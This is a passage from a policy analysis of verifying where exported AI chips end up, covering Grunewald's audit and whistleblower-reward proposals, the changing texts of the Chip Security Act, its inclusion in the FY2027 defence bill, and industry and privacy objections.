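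Grunewald estimates that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95 per cent chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months, if auditors visited larger sites more often. These inspections would cost about $2.5 million a year per million chips, or 0.005 per cent of the chips' price.

The figures imply a cost of about $3,000 a visit:

$2,500,000 ÷ (70 × 12) ≈ $3,000

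That estimate looks low for a visit that may include flights, a day of sampling and a written report. At $10,000 a visit, the total would be $8.4 million, still less than $10 a year per chip, for chips that cost tens of thousands of dollars. Grunewald's conclusion that the cost is negligible holds even if the estimate is several times too low.

The detection rate is more doubtful. At seventy inspections a month, auditors can reach at most 420 sites in six months. They would have a 95 per cent chance of catching the diversion of a random chip only if those sites held at least 95 per cent of all chips. That may well be true, because large data centres hold most of the chips. But smugglers don't divert chips at random. A smuggler who knew that auditors concentrated on big sites would put a front company in a small one, where a visit was much less likely.

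The importer also chooses and pays the auditor, so auditors who want repeat business may compete on leniency as well as price. Prosecutors allege that the defendants in the Super Micro case arranged for a "friendly" auditor. Under Grunewald's proposal, BIS could penalise a firm that didn't carry out its plan. BIS would have a better safeguard if it assigned the auditors itself, had importers pay for them through a common fund, and sent its own officers to repeat a few inspections without warning.

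Grunewald estimates, with high uncertainty, that three public staff could set up the scheme in two to five months and that six to 14 could run it. Every new owner of the chips would also have to hire an auditor, because otherwise a buyer could escape the inspections by selling the chips to an affiliate.

### Rewards for whistleblowers

The people who know most about a diversion are often those who packed the boxes, wrote the invoices or were told to stop asking questions. In April 2025 Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would pay such people for reporting. Grunewald (2025), in *A Whistleblower Incentive Program to Enforce U.S. Export Controls*, explains that an informant would receive 10 to 30 per cent of any resulting penalty, confidentiality and protection against retaliation.

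The model for paying informants is a programme at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial regulator, which has awarded them more than $2.2 billion. In one case, three insiders shared $83 million after Merrill Lynch paid $415 million for misusing customers' money. Awards for reporting chip smuggling could also be large, because BIS can impose a civil penalty of up to twice the value of a transaction. A $100 million shipment could bring a $200 million penalty and an award of $20 million to $60 million.

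An insider can also supply evidence of what a company knew, which location signals do not contain. According to Grunewald, BIS is reportedly reluctant to impose civil penalties unless it can show that a company positively knew of a violation. For example, when a location reading proves that a chip is in Shenzhen, where it should not be, an employee with the right emails may be able to prove that her manager knew it was going there.

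Large schemes need many helpers, which makes them vulnerable to informants. The alleged Super Micro scheme needed people to repack servers, build replicas and draw up false leases, and any of them might have reported it for a share of a penalty. The Singapore investigation of Aperia began with an anonymous tip-off, so people in this trade sometimes come forward even without a reward.

The reward's weakness is that it depends on somebody paying the penalty. Grunewald considers this the most serious drawback, because much of the smuggling seems to involve small resellers in places such as Singapore and Malaysia. If a warehouse worker reports a reseller that has no American assets, BIS may collect nothing. His 30 per cent share would then be worth nothing, which won't persuade him to risk his job. A modest fixed reward for information that leads investigators to the chips would solve part of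 this problem. The Senate bill would create a fund from penalties that could perhaps pay for it. But the median annual total of BIS's penalties since 1996 is only about $13 million, so the fund might start small.

Grunewald is less worried about false reports and staged violations. The SEC makes informants swear that their information is true and bans those who file frivolous reports, and a conspirator who staged a violation with his employer would collect at most 30 per cent of what the employer lost. He also stresses that rewards should come quickly, since few people will risk a career for one that arrives ten years later. BIS would need investigators to read the reports, though the fund could pay the investigators too.

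Rewards don't require anyone to know where a chip is, so they can't replace a central record. But they are cheap to add to one, and they work best against a company that keeps thorough records but falsifies them.

### How the Chip Security Act changed

The main attempt to create a duty in law is the Chip Security Act. Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced it in the House on 15 May 2025 with Bill Foster, a Democrat, as co-lead, and Senator Tom Cotton sponsored the Senate version, according to FDD Action (2026). The bill has changed a good deal since then:

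| Version | Deadline for the main requirement | What the mechanism must verify | Who must report a problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025, as introduced | 180 days after enactment | The chip's location | Holders of a licence or other authorisation |
| August 2025 amendment | One year | The chip's location | Holders of a licence or other authorisation |
| March 2026 committee text | One year | Whether the chip has gone illegally to a "destination of concern" | Left to a Commerce rule, which must include a reporting duty |
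| June 2026 amendment | One year | The same | Left to a Commerce rule, which *may* include a reporting duty |

The original text, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), required anyone with a licence or other authorisation to export the chips to tell BIS promptly if they obtained "credible information" that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user, or had been tampered with. But an exporter that made no effort to track its chips would rarely obtain such information. Most sales to South-East Asia also needed no licence at the time, so there might be no licence holder to report.

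The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, accepted regular audits and companies' own certifications in place of electronic location checks. By the end of August, another U.S. House of Representatives (2025) draft had doubled the time allowed from six months to a year.

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to American Compass, a think tank that supports the bill. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the committee's text, which would have made Commerce write a rule requiring a report to BIS whenever a mechanism *failed to confirm* that a chip hadn't gone to a destination of concern, with reasonable time allowed for repairs. This was much stronger than the 2025 duty, because a chip that stopped responding would eventually have to be reported.

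Huizenga's June version, offered as an amendment to the annual defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026), weakened the duty to report. The committee's text had said the Commerce rule "includes" a reporting requirement, but the amendment said it "may include" one. Commerce could therefore require a location check on every exported chip without requiring anyone to report a failed check.

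Huizenga's amendment would also leave Commerce to decide whether the exporter, customer, designer or auditor has to do the checking. The Commerce Secretary would have to require that chips "be secured by a chip security mechanism" and ask the public for advice on which categories of people should have the duty. The Secretary could set different requirements for different regions and parties. The amendment would exempt chips inside the United States and factories that only manufacture chips to somebody else's design.

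An operator could satisfy the amendment through regular on-site audits, timed replies to a trusted server, periodic attestations by a company headquartered in the United States, or other methods that Commerce accepts. An American cloud company could therefore vouch for its own chips, if Commerce was satisfied that it kept continuous control of them. This is reasonable for a company that never resells its servers and has a great deal to lose, but it also gives another advantage to buyers that have, or falsely claim to have, an American parent.

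Rehman, who says she has no legal experience, rightly objects to the bill's call for "periodic" audits, because an operator who knows the date of a visit has time to move or borrow servers. Commerce could solve this in its rule by requiring random visits. She also objects that the bill would allow BIS, but not require it, to keep a record of each chip's location and end user. The June version keeps that record optional, though it would let Commerce demand the necessary information from almost anyone involved in designing, selling, guarding or distributing the chips. If Commerce used that power, it would have most of the information CSET's central body needs.

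The amendment is also narrower than the original bill. The 2025 text covered diversion to the wrong user, wherever the chip was. The main requirement in the 2026 versions covers diversion to a destination of concern, which in June meant a country under a US arms embargo or any other country that Commerce chose. If a Malaysian company secretly sold its servers to a Chinese company's subsidiary across the street, the mechanism could work as designed and still not flag the sale.

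### The defence bill

The sponsors wanted to attach the Act to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, because Congress nearly always passes that bill. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported that by July 2026 lawmakers were moving to include three chip measures, which China's government denounced as a threat to global supply chains. Semafor reported in August that the White House opposed the measures. But Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reported that Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for the first time on 3 December.

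The negotiated text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December. It includes the Chip Security Act, according to Techkoll's *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) describes new requirements for businesses to track their chips, but doesn't specify which businesses or by when. The negotiators may have changed the June terms. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, told Shepardson and Freifeld that the negotiators had softened one of the other chip measures, which concerns chipmaking equipment.

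McGuire also said the bill would make Commerce require a licence for remote access to AI chips. If so, the bill would give BIS a much firmer legal basis for the kind of control the agency introduced in November.

On 9 December 2026, the bill still needed final votes in both chambers, and the House Rules Committee was due to consider it that day. If it became law on 31 December with the June deadlines unchanged, Commerce would have to give Congress an assessment of possible mechanisms by 29 July 2027 and proposed rules by 27 September. The requirement itself would follow by the end of 2027. Stronger mechanisms could take until the end of 2030, since Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to require them.

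The June requirement would cover chips already abroad only when someone re-exported or transferred them, so an exporter might have no new duty regarding an H100 it sold in 2025.

### What the opponents say

The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". That objection is now much weaker, because Nvidia has decided to require location software from foreign neoclouds and, according to Foster's account relayed by Newsroom America, privately thought the requirements doable. Neither piece of evidence shows that the checks would stop a determined smuggler.

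The industry's request for more preparation was more reasonable. In July 2025 the association and other trade groups asked for a review of technical feasibility and standards before any legislation, according to Transformer. Critics of the original deadline pointed out that major changes to a chip's design take two or three years. The June amendment met much of this criticism. Under it, the bill could not be read as requiring hardware changes, and Commerce would have to study costs and consult the industry before making its rule. Commerce could also waive the requirements if they unduly burdened American competitiveness and other conditions were met, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a quantitative justification.

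Opponents also fear that a foreign government that distrusts tracked chips might buy from Huawei instead, and the United States would then lose the sale and any knowledge of where the computing power was. Transformer pointed out in 2025 that Huawei was still far behind in quality and scale, which makes a sudden switch unlikely, but the risk grows as Chinese chips improve. China's objections are poor evidence of what other buyers would do, because the measures target China.

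Supporters, including a group of companies that wrote a letter backing the bill, think the checks could increase sales. *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support* reported their argument that companies could sell sensitive chips to Malaysia or Indonesia without fearing that the chips would go on to China. The June amendment would have Commerce recommend where it could relax export controls for chips with these mechanisms, but wouldn't require it to relax any. Data centres in Malaysia and Indonesia have more to gain from relaxed controls than they did when Huizenga introduced the bill, because both countries now face a licence requirement. If Commerce offered them faster licences in return for verified locations, many would probably accept the checks willingly.

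On privacy, the Center for AI Safety replies that the checks would collect far less than chip companies already gather about their customers, and that the Act "does not permit government surveillance". The comparison with chip companies is fair for a simple timing check, but the claim about surveillance is too strong, because both the 2025 bill and the June amendment would let Commerce keep a record of every covered chip's location and current end user abroad. Supporters could better argue that the record is worth having and that Congress should limit who may see it.

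Tech Policy Press argued that responsible American companies would bear most of the burden while smugglers carried on through third countries and complicated financing. Honest companies would certainly do most of the paperwork, as they do under any reporting law. The effect on smugglers depends on whether disconnecting a chip has consequences. Without the reporting duty, a smuggler could disconnect his chips, while an honest data centre would still have to pay for the software. If Commerce included the duty, the last known holder would have to explain where the chips had gone, though honest owners would sometimes have to explain harmless faults such as a broken cable.
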